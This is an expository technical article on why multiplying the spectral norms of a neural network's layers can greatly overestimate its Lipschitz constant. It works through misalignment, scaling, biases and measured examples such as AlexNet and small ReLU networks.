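# How loosely the product of layer spectral norms bounds a neural network's Lipschitz constant

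## The product bound and what it claims

A neural network is a function that turns one list of numbers, such as the brightness of every pixel in an image, into another, such as a score for each kind of object the image might show. The Lipschitz constant of a network is the most by which it can amplify a change of input. Precisely, it is the smallest number L such that every pair of inputs x and y satisfies

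‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ L · ‖x − y‖,

where ‖·‖ is ordinary Euclidean length. If L is 5, an input change of length 0.1 can never produce an output change longer than 0.5. Some functions have no finite constant at all. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, give the example of exp(x), which gets steeper without limit as x grows. The function tanh(x) never has a slope above 1, so its constant is 1.

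Scaman and Virmaux (2018) proved in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* that computing L exactly is NP-hard even for a two-layer network, so no known algorithm has a running time that stays manageable as the layers widen. An upper bound takes little computation. We find the most that each layer can amplify a change and multiply these numbers together. This is the product bound, which some papers call the trivial, naive or norm-product bound. In ordinarily trained deep networks, it can exceed the largest measured sensitivity by many orders of magnitude.

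*Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks* (Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky, 2017) bounds a classifier's error on unseen data by a quantity that scales with this product divided by the margin, which is the correct class's score minus the highest other score. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) explains a kind of robustness certificate that proves no input change shorter than a certain radius can alter the predicted class. The radius is the predicted class's lead over the next-highest score divided by √2 · L, so overestimating L by a factor of a thousand shrinks the radius by the same factor.

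### From one matrix to a whole network

A layer in a plain network multiplies its input by a matrix of weights W, adds a fixed vector (the bias), and then applies an activation function to each entry of the result. The spectral norm of W, written ‖W‖, is the largest factor by which W can stretch a vector, and it equals the largest singular value of W. For example, a matrix that triples the first coordinate and leaves the second unchanged has spectral norm 3. The bias cancels when one output is subtracted from another, so the linear step (multiplying by W and adding the bias) has a Lipschitz constant of exactly ‖W‖.

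The most common activation is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with 0. Its slope is 1 for positive inputs and 0 for negative ones. A unit's gate is the slope of its activation at a given input, so a ReLU unit is either open (slope 1) or shut (slope 0).

To follow a small change through all the layers we need the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of every output with respect to every input at one point. For a ReLU network with n weight matrices, the chain rule gives

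J(x) = Wₙ Dₙ₋₁(x) Wₙ₋₁ ⋯ D₁(x) W₁,

where each D is a diagonal matrix with the gates of one layer along its diagonal. The weights stay the same for every input, and only the gates change. A ReLU network has a Jacobian everywhere except on the thin boundaries where some gate switches, and L is the supremum of ‖J(x)‖ over all inputs. Scaman and Virmaux take this fact from a classical theorem of Rademacher.

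The product bound then needs one property of the spectral norm, submultiplicativity: ‖AB‖ ≤ ‖A‖ · ‖B‖. It holds because B stretches a vector by at most ‖B‖, and A stretches the result by at most ‖A‖. So

‖J(x)‖ ≤ ‖Wₙ‖ · ‖Dₙ₋₁(x)‖ · ‖Wₙ₋₁‖ ⋯ ‖D₁(x)‖ · ‖W₁‖

≤ ‖Wₙ‖ · ‖Wₙ₋₁‖ ⋯ ‖W₁‖,

because a diagonal matrix of zeros and ones never lengthens a vector. The last line does not contain x, so it bounds the Jacobian norm at every input, and hence L.

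The network f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(2x₁) − ReLU(x₂) shows how the product bound can exceed the true Lipschitz constant. Its first weight matrix doubles x₁ and keeps x₂, so its spectral norm is 2. Its second is the row (1, −1), with norm √2, so the product bound is 2√2, or about 2.83. When both inputs are positive, both ReLUs are active and the Jacobian is the row (2, −1), with norm √5, or about 2.24. The other activation patterns give norms of 2, 1 and 0. The true constant is the largest of these norms, √5, so the product bound is 26% too high.

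The same bound follows without derivatives, since the Lipschitz constant of a composition of two functions is at most the product of their constants. This version covers any activation whose slope never exceeds 1 in absolute value. Most common activations qualify, but Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, calculate a constant of about 1.13 for the smooth activation GELU, so a network with twelve GELU layers needs an extra factor of about 4.3 to make the product a valid bound. The sigmoid's constant is 1/4, so treating it as 1, as some earlier papers did, gives a valid but needlessly large bound.

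### Lower bounds, and which constant is meant

Since L is the supremum of the Jacobian norms, the norm at any single input is a lower bound on L. The largest norm over a set of tested inputs is called the sampled lower bound, and the true constant lies between it and the product. In the small network above, someone who tested only inputs with a negative x₂ would find a norm of at most 2 and could not tell from those tests that 2.24 was possible.

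In *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, Khromov and Singh (2023) trained a ReLU classifier on three overlapping groups of points in a plane until it classified every training point correctly. The product bound was 389.1, and the largest Jacobian norm on the training points was 135.8. They then evaluated the Jacobian at a million points spread over the whole input square and found a largest norm of 144.2, only slightly above the training maximum. Their explanation is that the function changes fastest near the boundary between classes, where training points tend to lie. This is plausible, but such a dense search is feasible only in very low dimensions, so nobody can use it to check whether an image network has larger Jacobian norms away from the test points.

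The overestimation factor is the product bound divided by the true Lipschitz constant. When the true constant is unknown, researchers divide by a sampled lower bound instead, which gives an upper bound on the factor. For the plane classifier, this upper bound is 2.9 using the value from the training points and 2.7 using the value from the million-point search.

Papers also use "Lipschitz constant" for different things, which causes much confusion about looseness. The global constant covers every possible input, including arrays of pixels that no camera will ever produce. A local Lipschitz constant covers a stated region, usually a ball around one input. It cannot exceed the global constant, and it never shrinks as the ball grows. *Analytical bounds on the local Lipschitz constants of affine-ReLU functions* (2020) shows the same pattern in upper bounds for single layers, which increase with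 the radius and approach the spectral norm of the layer's matrix when the ball is large. The largest Jacobian norm on a dataset is weaker still, because it covers only the data points and guarantees nothing about the space between them. Khromov and Singh want to estimate an "effective" constant, which covers the data distribution and its neighbourhood, and they use the value on the data to approximate it from below. The product is an upper bound on the global constant, and therefore on all the others.

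### Convolutions, residual blocks and normalization

The early layers of image networks are usually convolutions, which slide a small filter across the image. A convolution is linear, so it can be written as a matrix, but the matrix is huge. For a 32 × 32 image with 64 channels in and 64 out, it has 65,536 rows and as many columns. The product bound uses the spectral norm of this full matrix, which differs from the norm of the small filter written out as a matrix.

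The norm is easier to compute if the image wraps around at its edges (circular padding). A Fourier transform then splits the big matrix into separate small ones, one per spatial frequency, which act only across channels. The norm of the convolution is the largest norm among these small matrices (*Spectral Norm of Convolutional Layers with Circular and Zero Paddings*, 2024). In the example, there are 1,024 of them, each 64 × 64. Most networks surround the image with zeros instead. *Asymptotic Singular Value Distribution of Linear Convolutional Layers* (2020) proves that the norm is then at most the largest value over all frequencies, so the Fourier calculation still gives an upper bound.

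Power iteration estimates the spectral norm ‖W‖ of any linear layer W. It starts with a random vector v, then repeatedly multiplies it by W and by the transpose of W and rescales the result to length 1. The vector turns towards the direction that W stretches most, and the length of Wv approaches ‖W‖ from below, so stopping early can underestimate the norm and invalidate a certificate. Scaman and Virmaux observed that automatic differentiation software can do both multiplications without writing the matrix down, because their result is the gradient of ½‖f(v) − f(0)‖², where f is the layer.

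A residual block adds its input x to the output of a branch g, giving x + g(x). The identity term preserves the length of a change in x, and the branch multiplies that length by at most its Lipschitz constant, Lip(g). The block's constant is therefore at most 1 + Lip(g). The product bound multiplies these block bounds, so sixteen blocks in a row, each with a branch of constant 1, give 2¹⁶, or 65,536.

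Batch normalization rescales each channel using its mean and variance. During training these come from the current batch, so one image's output depends on the others in the batch. At test time the network uses stored values, so the layer is a fixed multiplication and shift per channel. *Regularisation of Neural Networks by Enforcing Lipschitz Continuity* (2018) gives the layer's Lipschitz constant as the largest value of |γ|/√Var over the channels, where γ is a learned scale. Implementations add a small ε to the variance, and the factor is large only where the variance is small, as *The Hidden Power of Normalization Layers in Neural Networks* (2025) points out. According to *Efficient Bound of Lipschitz Constant for Convolutional Layers by Gram Iteration* (2023), calculations for whole networks rarely include this factor. Because the factor can be above 1, a product that omits it may not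 be an upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant.

### Why attention has no global constant

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, rely on self-attention. Self-attention takes a sequence of vectors, called tokens, and each output is a weighted average of them. The weights come from dot products between tokens, which a softmax function turns into positive numbers that sum to 1. Kim and colleagues proved that self-attention has no finite Lipschitz constant when the inputs can be arbitrarily large.

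Their argument is easiest to follow when each token is a single number. The weight that token i gives to token j is then proportional to exp(a·xᵢ·xⱼ), where a is a learned constant other than zero. Set xᵢ to 0. All N weights become equal, and the output for token i is the plain average of the tokens. Now move xᵢ slightly. The weights tilt towards one end of the sequence's range of values, and the output moves at a rate of

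1/N + a · (variance of the tokens).

That variance is unbounded. With a = 1, the rate is 25.5 for two tokens at 0 and 10, and 2,500.5 for two tokens at 0 and 100. No single L covers every case, so there is no finite factor to put into the product.

Restricting the inputs to a ball makes the Lipschitz constant finite but dependent on the ball's size. Luo and colleagues report a bound by Castin and colleagues that, for large balls, grows with the square of the radius and the square root of the number of tokens. Kim and colleagues instead changed the attention mechanism, replacing the dot product with a negative squared distance and using the same matrix for queries and keys. Their version has a finite global bound, though it still grows with sequence length. Layer normalization, another standard transformer component, has a similar problem. Brau and colleagues note that its amplification grows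 without limit as the variance within a token approaches zero. For these reasons, most of the literature on the product bound deals with fully connected and convolutional networks.

### The first calculation, on AlexNet

As far as Scaman and Virmaux could tell, the product bound for neural networks first appeared in Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. That paper also introduced the term "adversarial examples" for images that a network misclassifies after a change too small for people to notice. Szegedy and colleagues found such images for every network they tried. To measure how unstable a network could be, they computed the norm of each weight layer in AlexNet, an image classifier with five convolutional and three fully connected layers. They reported the norms separately, and the last column below shows them multiplied together.

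| Layer | Spectral norm | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Convolution 1 | 2.75 | 2.75 |
| Convolution 2 | 10 | 27.5 |
| Convolution 3 | 7 | 193 |
| Convolution 4 | 7.5 | 1,444 |
| Convolution 5 | 11 | 15,881 |
| Fully connected 1 | 3.12 | 49,550 |
| Fully connected 2 | 4 | 198,198 |
| Fully connected 3 | 4 | 792,792 |

No single layer amplifies a change by more than 11, yet the product is about 790,000. That product covers only the weight layers. Szegedy and colleagues treated max-pooling, which keeps the largest value in each small window, as having a Lipschitz constant of 1, which is correct when the windows do not overlap. When they overlap, one pixel can be the largest in several windows, so the Gram iteration paper bounds the constant by the number of times a pixel can recur across windows.

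Szegedy and colleagues found that their numbers were consistent with the existence of adversarial examples and that instability could arise as early as the first layer. They concluded that a small upper bound rules out adversarial examples, but a large one does not prove that a network has them. They suggested penalizing the layer norms during training.

AlexNet's bound is far too large to be useful for certifying robustness. If the winning class led by 10 points, the certified radius would be 10/(√2 × 792,792), or about 0.000009. Changing one pixel by a single step out of 255 moves the image by about 0.004 on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. Scaman and Virmaux repeated the calculation with different AlexNet weights and got 36.2 million. They thought this was probably well above the true constant but couldn't tell by how much.

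## Why multiplying layer norms overestimates the network

The product bound is exact only when one small change of input gets the maximum stretch at every layer. Every weight matrix W has a direction that it stretches most, its top input direction v, and it turns v into ‖W‖ times another unit vector u, its top output direction. (In linear algebra these are the first right and left singular vectors of W.) A change that leaves layer k along uₖ passes through that layer's gates and then meets the next matrix, which stretches it by the full ‖Wₖ₊₁‖ only if it arrives along vₖ₊₁. Scaman and Virmaux state the resulting condition. The product equals the Lipschitz constant only if, at some input x,

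Dₖ(x) uₖ = ± vₖ₊₁ for every k from 1 to n − 1.

If several directions tie for the largest stretch, any of them can serve as u or v.

For ReLU, the condition requires uₖ and vₖ₊₁ to agree, up to sign, before the gates act. Both vectors have length 1, and gates of 0 and 1 can shorten a vector but never lengthen it, so the gates must be open at every unit where uₖ has a nonzero entry. Gates open at all those units leave uₖ unchanged. Gates can turn a vector towards vₖ₊₁ only by deleting part of it, which shortens it.

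The small network of the previous section, ReLU(2x₁) − ReLU(x₂), fails this test. Its first matrix stretches most along the first axis and its second stretches most along (1, −1)/√2, and this 45-degree mismatch causes the entire 26% excess.

Kuang, Xu and colleagues (2026) prove in *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* that the product is exact for a single square weight matrix with an activation before it, and for almost all weights and biases with an activation after it. An overestimate requires at least two weight matrices. *Stable Rank Normalization for Improved Generalization in Neural Networks and GANs* (2019) gives the alignment condition in terms of the derivatives of neighbouring layers.

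### Misaligned directions

Misalignment loosens the bound even without activations. For large N, an N × N matrix whose entries are independent Gaussians with standard deviation σ has a spectral norm of about 2σ√N, but it stretches a typical vector by only about σ√N. If each layer is an independent matrix of this kind, the top output direction of one has no relation to the top input direction of the next, so the next stretches it by only about σ√N. The product of the layer norms therefore grows by a factor of about 2σ√N per layer, while the norm of the combined matrix grows by only about σ√N.

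Zhou and Schoellig (2019) give both estimates in *An Analysis of the Expressiveness of Deep Neural Network Architectures*. They prove the estimate for the product of norms as an upper bound and conjecture the estimate for the norm of the multiplied-out matrix. Both came close to the values they computed from sampled weights. By these estimates, the ratio between the two roughly doubles with each added layer, so ten more layers multiply it by about 1,000. Zhou and Schoellig also treat the norm of the multiplied-out matrix as a lower bound on the network's Lipschitz constant, which is wrong for some ReLU networks. For example, ReLU(−ReLU(x)) is 0 for every x, so its Lipschitz constant is 0, but its weights multiply to −1, which has norm 1.

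With activations in place, the gates matter too. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) points out that the product makes no use of slope restriction, the fact that the slopes of ReLU, sigmoid and tanh always lie between 0 and 1. A tighter bound that does use it is the largest value of

‖Wₙ Dₙ₋₁ Wₙ₋₁ ⋯ D₁ W₁‖

over all diagonal matrices D with entries between 0 and 1. Pintore and Després (2024), in *Computable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, note that the norm is convex in each D, so it reaches its maximum where every gate is exactly 0 or 1. That leaves a finite list to check, but the list doubles with every hidden unit. Five hidden layers of 20 units have 2¹⁰⁰ settings, or about 10³⁰.

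Scaman and Virmaux's SeqLip cuts this problem into pieces with one gate layer each. It starts from the singular value decomposition of each matrix, Wₖ = UₖΣₖVₖᵀ. Here Uₖ and Vₖ are orthogonal matrices, which preserve length, and Σₖ is diagonal and holds the singular values, largest first. SeqLip then splits each inner Σₖ into two square roots and assigns one to the gates before it and one to the gates after it. For three weight matrices, this gives

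L ≤ max over D₂ of ‖Σ₃ V₃ᵀ D₂ U₂ Σ₂^½‖ × max over D₁ of ‖Σ₂^½ V₂ᵀ D₁ U₁ Σ₁‖.

The outermost matrices U₃ and V₁ drop out because they don't change any length. Each maximum involves a single gate layer, so the numbers of settings add up instead of multiplying, and the five layers of 20 units now need about 5.2 million checks. However, SeqLip chooses the gates of each layer separately, so it may choose a combination that no input produces.

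Scaman and Virmaux enumerated the settings for layers of up to about 20 units. For wider layers they searched by gradient ascent, which came within 1% of the exact maximum whenever they could compute it. But gradient ascent can stop below the maximum, so its result is an estimate of the SeqLip bound and may not be a valid upper bound on the Lipschitz constant.

Another correction, due to Combettes and Pesquet, needs no search. Pintore and Després derive it by writing each gate matrix as D = ½(I + Z), where I is the identity and the entries of Z lie between −1 and 1. Multiplying everything out gives a sum of terms, and in some of them neighbouring weight matrices stand next to each other with nothing in between. For two weight matrices the bound is

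½‖W₂W₁‖ + ½‖W₂‖·‖W₁‖.

For ReLU(2x₁) − ReLU(x₂), the corrected bound is 2.53, between the product of the layer norms, 2.83, and the true constant, 2.24. The bound is a sum of 2ⁿ⁻¹ terms for n weight matrices. One term is always the full product divided by 2ⁿ⁻¹, so the correction can remove at most a factor of 2 per activation layer.

### Where the factor of 1/π comes from

How much could SeqLip gain in a favourable case? Scaman and Virmaux's Theorem 3 answers in terms of two quantities. The ratio rₖ is the second-largest singular value of Wₖ divided by the largest. The overlap mₖ is the largest value of |⟨Dₖuₖ, vₖ₊₁⟩| over all gate settings, that is, how much of the top output direction the gates can line up with the next top input direction. SeqLip is then at most the product bound times one factor

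√((1 − rₖ − rₖ₊₁)·mₖ² + rₖ + rₖ₊₁ + rₖrₖ₊₁)

for each activation layer. If the ratios are negligible, the factor is simply mₖ.

Their Lemma 2 gives mₖ for random directions. Let u and v be independent random unit vectors with N entries, and let g₁, …, g_N be the gates. The overlap is the sum of gᵢuᵢvᵢ, and we make it as large as possible by opening the gates where uᵢvᵢ is positive and shutting the others. (Keeping only the negative terms gives the same size in the limit.) To get a random direction, we draw N standard Gaussian numbers and divide by the length of the resulting vector, which is close to √N. With U and V for the Gaussian numbers, the best overlap is about

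(1/N) · Σ max(0, UᵢVᵢ),

an average that approaches the expected value of max(0, UV) as N grows. UV is as likely to be negative as positive, and symmetrically so, which makes this expected value half of E|UV|. By independence E|UV| = E|U| · E|V|, and the mean absolute value of a standard Gaussian number is √(2/π). So

m ≈ ½ · √(2/π) · √(2/π) = 1/π ≈ 0.318.

Without gates, the overlap between two random directions would shrink towards 0 as N grows. It reaches 0.318 only because the gates are chosen to make it as large as possible.

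Under these assumptions, every activation layer cuts the bound by a factor of π. A network with five weight matrices has four activation layers, so the bound falls by a factor of π⁴, or about 97. Scaman and Virmaux checked this on artificial networks with 100 units per layer. They built each weight matrix from random orthogonal matrices, with a largest singular value of 1 and all the others equal to r. The product bound is therefore 1 at any depth, but SeqLip fell as they added layers and closely followed the predicted limit when r was small.

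Trained networks break both assumptions. Training adjusts all the layers together to reduce one loss, so there is no reason to expect the singular vectors of neighbouring layers to be independent, and Luo and colleagues also note that they are not. The second singular value may also be close to the first, and the theorem's guarantee weakens quickly as the ratio r of the second to the first grows. With random directions and the same r in both layers, the guaranteed factor is 0.32 at r = 0, 0.54 at r = 0.1 and 0.85 at r = 0.3. It passes 1 a little above r = 0.4, beyond which the theorem no longer guarantees any improvement. On a trained AlexNet with seven activation layers, the product was less than 7 times Scaman and Virmaux's estimate of SeqLip, whereas the ideal ratio is π⁷, or about 3,000. But SeqLip is itself only an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant, so this modest improvement does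 not show that the product was close to the true value.

### Badly scaled units

Some of the excess comes from the way the weights happen to be written down. Consider a ReLU network with two weight matrices,

W₁ = diag(10, 1) and W₂ = diag(1, 10),

where diag lists the entries on the diagonal. Each matrix has spectral norm 10, so the product bound is 100. But the two coordinates never mix. The first gets a factor of 10 and then 1, the second a factor of 1 and then 10, and the true constant is 10.

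ReLU satisfies ReLU(ax) = a·ReLU(x) for every positive a, so we can divide a unit's incoming weights and bias by a positive number and multiply its outgoing weights by the same number without changing the function. This diagonal rescaling replaces W₁ by Λ⁻¹W₁ and W₂ by W₂Λ, where Λ is a diagonal matrix with one such number per unit. In the example, Λ = diag(√10, 1/√10) turns both matrices into √10 times the identity. Both then stretch all directions equally, so there is no misalignment between them, and the product of their norms is 10, the exact Lipschitz constant.

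Rescaling can just as easily loosen the bound. With Λ = diag(1,000,000, 1), the first matrix becomes diag(0.00001, 1), which has norm 1, and the second becomes diag(1,000,000, 10). The product bound is now a million, though the function is the same. Kuang and colleagues use this kind of scaling to prove in Theorem 2.4 that every ReLU network has an equivalent one whose product bound is as large as we like. As one unit's factor λ grows, its outgoing weights grow in proportion, but the norm of the incoming matrix does not fall to zero, because the other units' incoming weights stay the same.

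The overestimation factor is thus a property of the weights rather than of the function they compute. Two networks with identical outputs on every input can have very different factors. Training influences which set of weights we get. *Path-conditioned training* (2026) notes that gradient flow, the idealized version of gradient descent with infinitely small steps, depends on the scaling it starts from. A large measured factor may therefore reflect the optimizer and starting weights more than the learned function.

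The cheap correction is to search for the Λ that makes the product smallest. For a network with n weight matrices, Kuang and colleagues write the bound as

L ≤ min ‖WₙΛₙ₋₁‖ · ‖Λₙ₋₁⁻¹Wₙ₋₁Λₙ₋₂‖ ⋯ ‖Λ₁⁻¹W₁‖,

where the minimum is over all positive diagonal matrices Λ₁, …, Λₙ₋₁. This holds for any 1-Lipschitz activation, including tanh, for which rescaling the actual weights would change the function. The reason is that diagonal matrices commute, so Λ⁻¹DΛ = D, and we can insert Λ and its inverse around the gates in the Jacobian without changing it. The search is also safe to stop at any time. Every Λ gives a valid upper bound, and a poor search only gives a looser one.

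Kuang and colleagues tried this on a classifier for MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. The network had 784 inputs, two hidden layers of 100 ReLU units and 10 outputs. They trained it with stochastic gradient descent to at least 97% test accuracy, then compared the plain product with the best rescaled product they could find and with ECLipsE, a semidefinite programming method.

| Bound | Value | Time |
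|---|---|---|
| Product of spectral norms | 26.78 | not reported |
| Product after optimized rescaling | 21.94 | 31 seconds |
| ECLipsE | 17.88 | 4 minutes 46 seconds |

Rescaling lowered the bound 54% as much as ECLipsE did, in about a ninth of the time. Kuang and colleagues conclude that more than half of the semidefinite method's tightness comes from optimal scaling. That is fair for this network, although the share is 49% if we compare ratios instead of differences. The result comes from one shallow network, and they report no lower bound on its constant, so we can't tell how far the bound of 17.88 is above the true value. They also say that the gap between rescaling and the semidefinite methods almost disappears for networks trained with an adaptive optimizer, but they give no numbers.

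### Path norms

Some bounds do not depend on the scaling because they use the products of weights along paths through the network. A path starts at an input, passes through one unit in each hidden layer and ends at an output. Rescaling a hidden unit divides the path's weight into that unit by some factor and multiplies its weight out of the unit by the same factor, so the product does not change. Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues (2024) illustrate this with one hidden layer in *A rescaling-invariant Lipschitz bound based on path-metrics for modern ReLU network parameterizations*. If unit i has incoming weights uᵢ and outgoing weights vᵢ, the products along its paths are the entries of uᵢvᵢᵀ, and replacing uᵢ by λuᵢ and vᵢ by vᵢ/λ changes none of them.

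A path norm combines the absolute values of these products into one number. Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues (2023), in *A path-norm toolkit for modern networks*, use it to bound the Lipschitz constant when input and output changes are measured by their largest entry rather than their Euclidean length. For each output, we add up the absolute values of the products for all paths that end there, and the largest sum is the bound. In a plain ReLU network without biases, we can compute these sums without listing the paths by replacing every weight with its absolute value, feeding in a vector of ones and reading off the outputs. If the network uses max-pooling, each pooling unit has to pass on the sum of its inputs instead of their maximum for this calculation.

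In the network with diag(10, 1) and diag(1, 10), only two paths have a nonzero product, one per output, and each product is 10. The path norm is therefore 10, and rescaling doesn't change it. The matching layer-by-layer bound multiplies the largest row sum of absolute weights in each layer, which gives 10 × 10 = 100 before rescaling. Gonon and colleagues prove that the path norm never exceeds this product of row sums and that the two are equal after a suitable rescaling. So when distance is measured this way, one pass through the network computes the bound that the best possible rescaling would give. No such one-pass calculation is available for spectral norms, so Kuang and colleagues had to run an optimizer.

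The product of layer norms can also exceed the path norm by any amount. Suppose the first layer's only nonzero weights go into unit 1, and the second layer's only nonzero weights come out of unit 2. Every path then includes a zero weight, so the path norm is 0, while the product of layer norms can be arbitrarily large.

Path norms don't replace spectral norms, however. We can convert a path-norm bound to Euclidean distance, because the largest entry of a vector is never greater than its length, but in the example this gives √(10² + 10²), or about 14.1, when the true constant is 10. Worse, taking absolute values discards the signs of the weights. Pintore and Després give the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (−1, 1), whose spectral norm rises from √2 to 2 when its entries are replaced by their absolute values. The difference grows with size. A 64 × 64 matrix of ones and minus ones with orthogonal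 rows has spectral norm 8, which becomes 64 without the signs. In wide layers with mixed signs, a path-norm bound can therefore be much looser than the product of spectral norms.

### Layers that undo one another

Rescaling individual units can't remove every bad choice of weights. To isolate what remains, Kuang and colleagues study a network with no activations at all, whose square weight matrices multiply to the identity. The true constant is 1. Their Theorem 2.5 says that the product bound is also 1 exactly when every matrix has a condition number of 1, that is, when each matrix stretches all directions equally. The proof takes one line. If the product of norms is 1, then

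1 ≥ ‖Wₙ‖ · ‖Wₙ₋₁ ⋯ W₁‖ = ‖Wₙ‖ · ‖Wₙ⁻¹‖,

and the right-hand side is the condition number of Wₙ, which is never below 1. The same argument then works down through the other layers.

Suppose a two-layer linear network applies two shears that cancel. W₁ sends (x₁, x₂) to (x₁ + 10x₂, x₂), and W₂ subtracts the 10x₂ again. Each matrix has a spectral norm of about 10.1, so the product bound is 102, although the network computes the identity, whose Lipschitz constant is 1. The best diagonal rescaling lowers the bound to 20. Because the network is linear, we could instead insert any invertible matrix and its inverse between the layers. Choosing W₁⁻¹ and W₁ would make both layers the identity and lower the bound to 1. We couldn't do this with a ReLU between the layers, because ReLU commutes only with invertible matrices that scale the units by positive numbers, reorder them, or both.

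Adding a ReLU between the two shears, with no biases, prevents them from cancelling on some inputs. When both units are active, the network is still the identity and its Jacobian has norm 1. When only one is active, the second layer either subtracts a term that isn't present or fails to subtract one that is, and the Jacobian norm is √101, or about 10.05. This is the network's true Lipschitz constant, so the product of layer norms overestimates it by a factor of about 10, compared with 102 in the linear network. If biases kept both units active on all realistic inputs, every Jacobian sampled from those inputs would have norm 1, but the global constant would still be 10.05.

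Theorem 2.5 is thus a result about an idealized model, and Kuang and colleagues present it as one. Real networks have more parameters than they need, so training can often lower the product while barely changing the function. Drawing on the theorem, the researchers therefore propose penalizing the product during training.

### Biases and dead units

The product bound ignores the biases. But they decide which gates can be open together, and that can change the true constant completely. In the most extreme case a ReLU unit stays shut for every input, and researchers call it dead. Kuang and colleagues give the example

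y = ReLU(1000x), z = ReLU(−1000y).

The product bound is 1,000,000, but the true Lipschitz constant is 0. Since y is never negative, −1000y is never positive, so z is always 0. The overestimation factor is therefore infinite.

It costs almost nothing to catch this example. After a ReLU layer all values are at least 0, so a unit whose incoming weights and bias are all zero or negative can never open, and we can delete it before we calculate the norms. Other cases are much harder. Consider a unit built as

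z = 1,000,000 · ReLU(1 − ReLU(y − 5)).

A unit can have a slope of minus a million when its input y is between 5 and 6, and a slope of 0 everywhere else. The steep slope affects the network's Lipschitz constant only if some network input can put y in that range, and y may itself be the result of many layers. Kuang and colleagues use a unit of this form to show that the constant can change by a factor of a million depending on whether y can reach that range.

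Their Theorem 2.2 shows that biases matter even if no unit is dead. Take one input, d hidden ReLU units with incoming weights of 1, and outgoing weights that alternate between −1 and 1:

f(x) = −ReLU(x + b₁) + ReLU(x + b₂) − ReLU(x + b₃) + ⋯

Both weight matrices have norm √d, so the product bound is d. If all the biases are 1, the units cancel in pairs, so f and its Lipschitz constant are both 0. If the biases alternate between 1 and −1, then for x between −1 and 1 only the units with a minus sign are active, and the slope is −d/2. With 100 units, the product bound is 100, but the true constant is 0 or 50, depending only on the biases. Kuang and colleagues prove the same kind of result for tanh. For the sine function, a suitable choice of biases reduces the constant from the full product to 0.

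The first version has a simple fix as well. Units with identical incoming weights and biases compute the same output, so we can merge them and add their outgoing weights, which here sum to zero. But suppose half of the biases are 0.999 instead of 1. For x between −1 and −0.999, only the units with a bias of 1 are open, and the slope is −50 again. The output changes by only 0.05 over all inputs, so almost every test point would have a Jacobian norm of 0. The product of 100 is only twice the true constant of 50, but someone who divided it by a sampled lower bound could conclude that it was thousands of times too large, or even infinitely too large.

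No method that uses only the weights can give a bound below d/2 here, because its bound must hold for every choice of biases, and with these weights some choice reaches d/2. Similarly, in the dead-unit example, a bias of 1 on the output unit makes z = ReLU(1 − 1000y), which has a slope of minus a million for x between 0 and 0.000001. Kuang and colleagues raise the same objection to LipSDP and other semidefinite methods, which ignore biases and so must allow for the worst ones.

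### Overlap between the causes, and growth with depth

The corrections overlap, so we can't multiply their separate gains. The table shows the effect of two of them on each example network. "Free gates" is the largest Jacobian norm when every gate can be open or shut regardless of the input. SeqLip calculates the same quantity when a network has only two weight matrices.

| Network | Product | Best rescaling | Free gates | True constant |
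|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU(2x₁) − ReLU(x₂) | 2.83 | 2.24 | 2.24 | 2.24 |
| diag(10, 1), then diag(1, 10) | 100 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Two opposite shears with ReLU between | 102 | 20.05 | 10.05 | 10.05 |
| 100 units of alternating sign, equal biases | 100 | 100 | 50 | 0 |
| ReLU(1000x), then ReLU(−1000y) | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 0 |

Rescaling and free gates each remove the whole overestimate for the top two networks, so what looks like bad scaling there is also misalignment. In the second network, W₁'s top output direction is the first axis and W₂'s top input direction is the second axis, so the two are at right angles. Free gates do at least as well as rescaling in every row, but only because these networks are shallow enough to treat exactly. With three or more weight matrices, SeqLip's square-root split depends on the singular values of the inner matrices, and bad scaling can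 inflate SeqLip too.

The overestimate can compound with depth. At the input where the network amplifies a small change most, each matrix stretches that change by some fraction of the matrix's spectral norm, and each gate layer keeps some fraction of the change's length. The overestimation factor is exactly 1 divided by the product of these fractions. If the fraction is one half at each of ten steps, the factor is 1,024. If it is 0.8, the factor is about 9.

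Misalignment compounds in this way because it can recur between every pair of neighbouring layers. At the ideal rate of π per activation layer, twelve activation layers produce an overestimate by a factor of nearly a million. Bad scaling compounds if it affects each hidden layer, since each has its own matrix Λ, but a single badly scaled unit in one layer inflates the bound only once. Ill-conditioned layers compound when successive pairs cancel. For example, three pairs of shears in a row, without activations, have a product bound of about a million even though they compose to the identity.

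According to Kuang and colleagues, biases can loosen the bound by a factor proportional to the width at each layer. The resulting overestimate can therefore also grow exponentially with depth. One dead unit in a wide layer may loosen the bound very little, but if every unit in a layer is dead, the whole network is constant and the overestimation factor is infinite, however many layers follow.

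## How large the overestimate is in measured networks

The overestimation factor is at most the product bound divided by a sampled lower bound on the Lipschitz constant, and at least the product bound divided by a tighter upper bound. For example, if SeqLip, which optimizes the gates one layer at a time, gives an upper bound of a fifth of the product, then the product is at least five times the true constant.

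The lower and upper bounds on the Lipschitz constant are often far apart, but for networks with two inputs, we can get close to the true constant by searching the input plane densely.

### Networks with two inputs

Scaman and Virmaux generated 15,000 points from a smooth random function of two variables and trained ReLU networks of four depths, with 20 units per layer, to reproduce it. They computed each network's Jacobian on a grid of inputs and treated the largest norm as the true Lipschitz constant.

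| Layers | Product | SeqLip | Largest norm at data points | Grid search | Product ÷ grid | SeqLip ÷ grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 33.0 | 21.5 | 4.36 | 6.56 | 5.0 | 3.3 |
| 5 | 134 | 72.9 | 6.77 | 7.10 | 19 | 10 |
| 7 | 295 | 130 | 5.40 | 6.51 | 45 | 20 |
| 10 | 19,248 | 2,463 | 10.04 | 17.1 | 1,126 | 144 |

The product grows by a factor of 583 from four layers to ten, while the grid value grows by a factor of 2.6. All four networks fit the same data, so their outputs must change at roughly the same rates. The extra layers add factors to the product without making the function much steeper. The table has only one network per depth, so it can't establish an exact growth rate.

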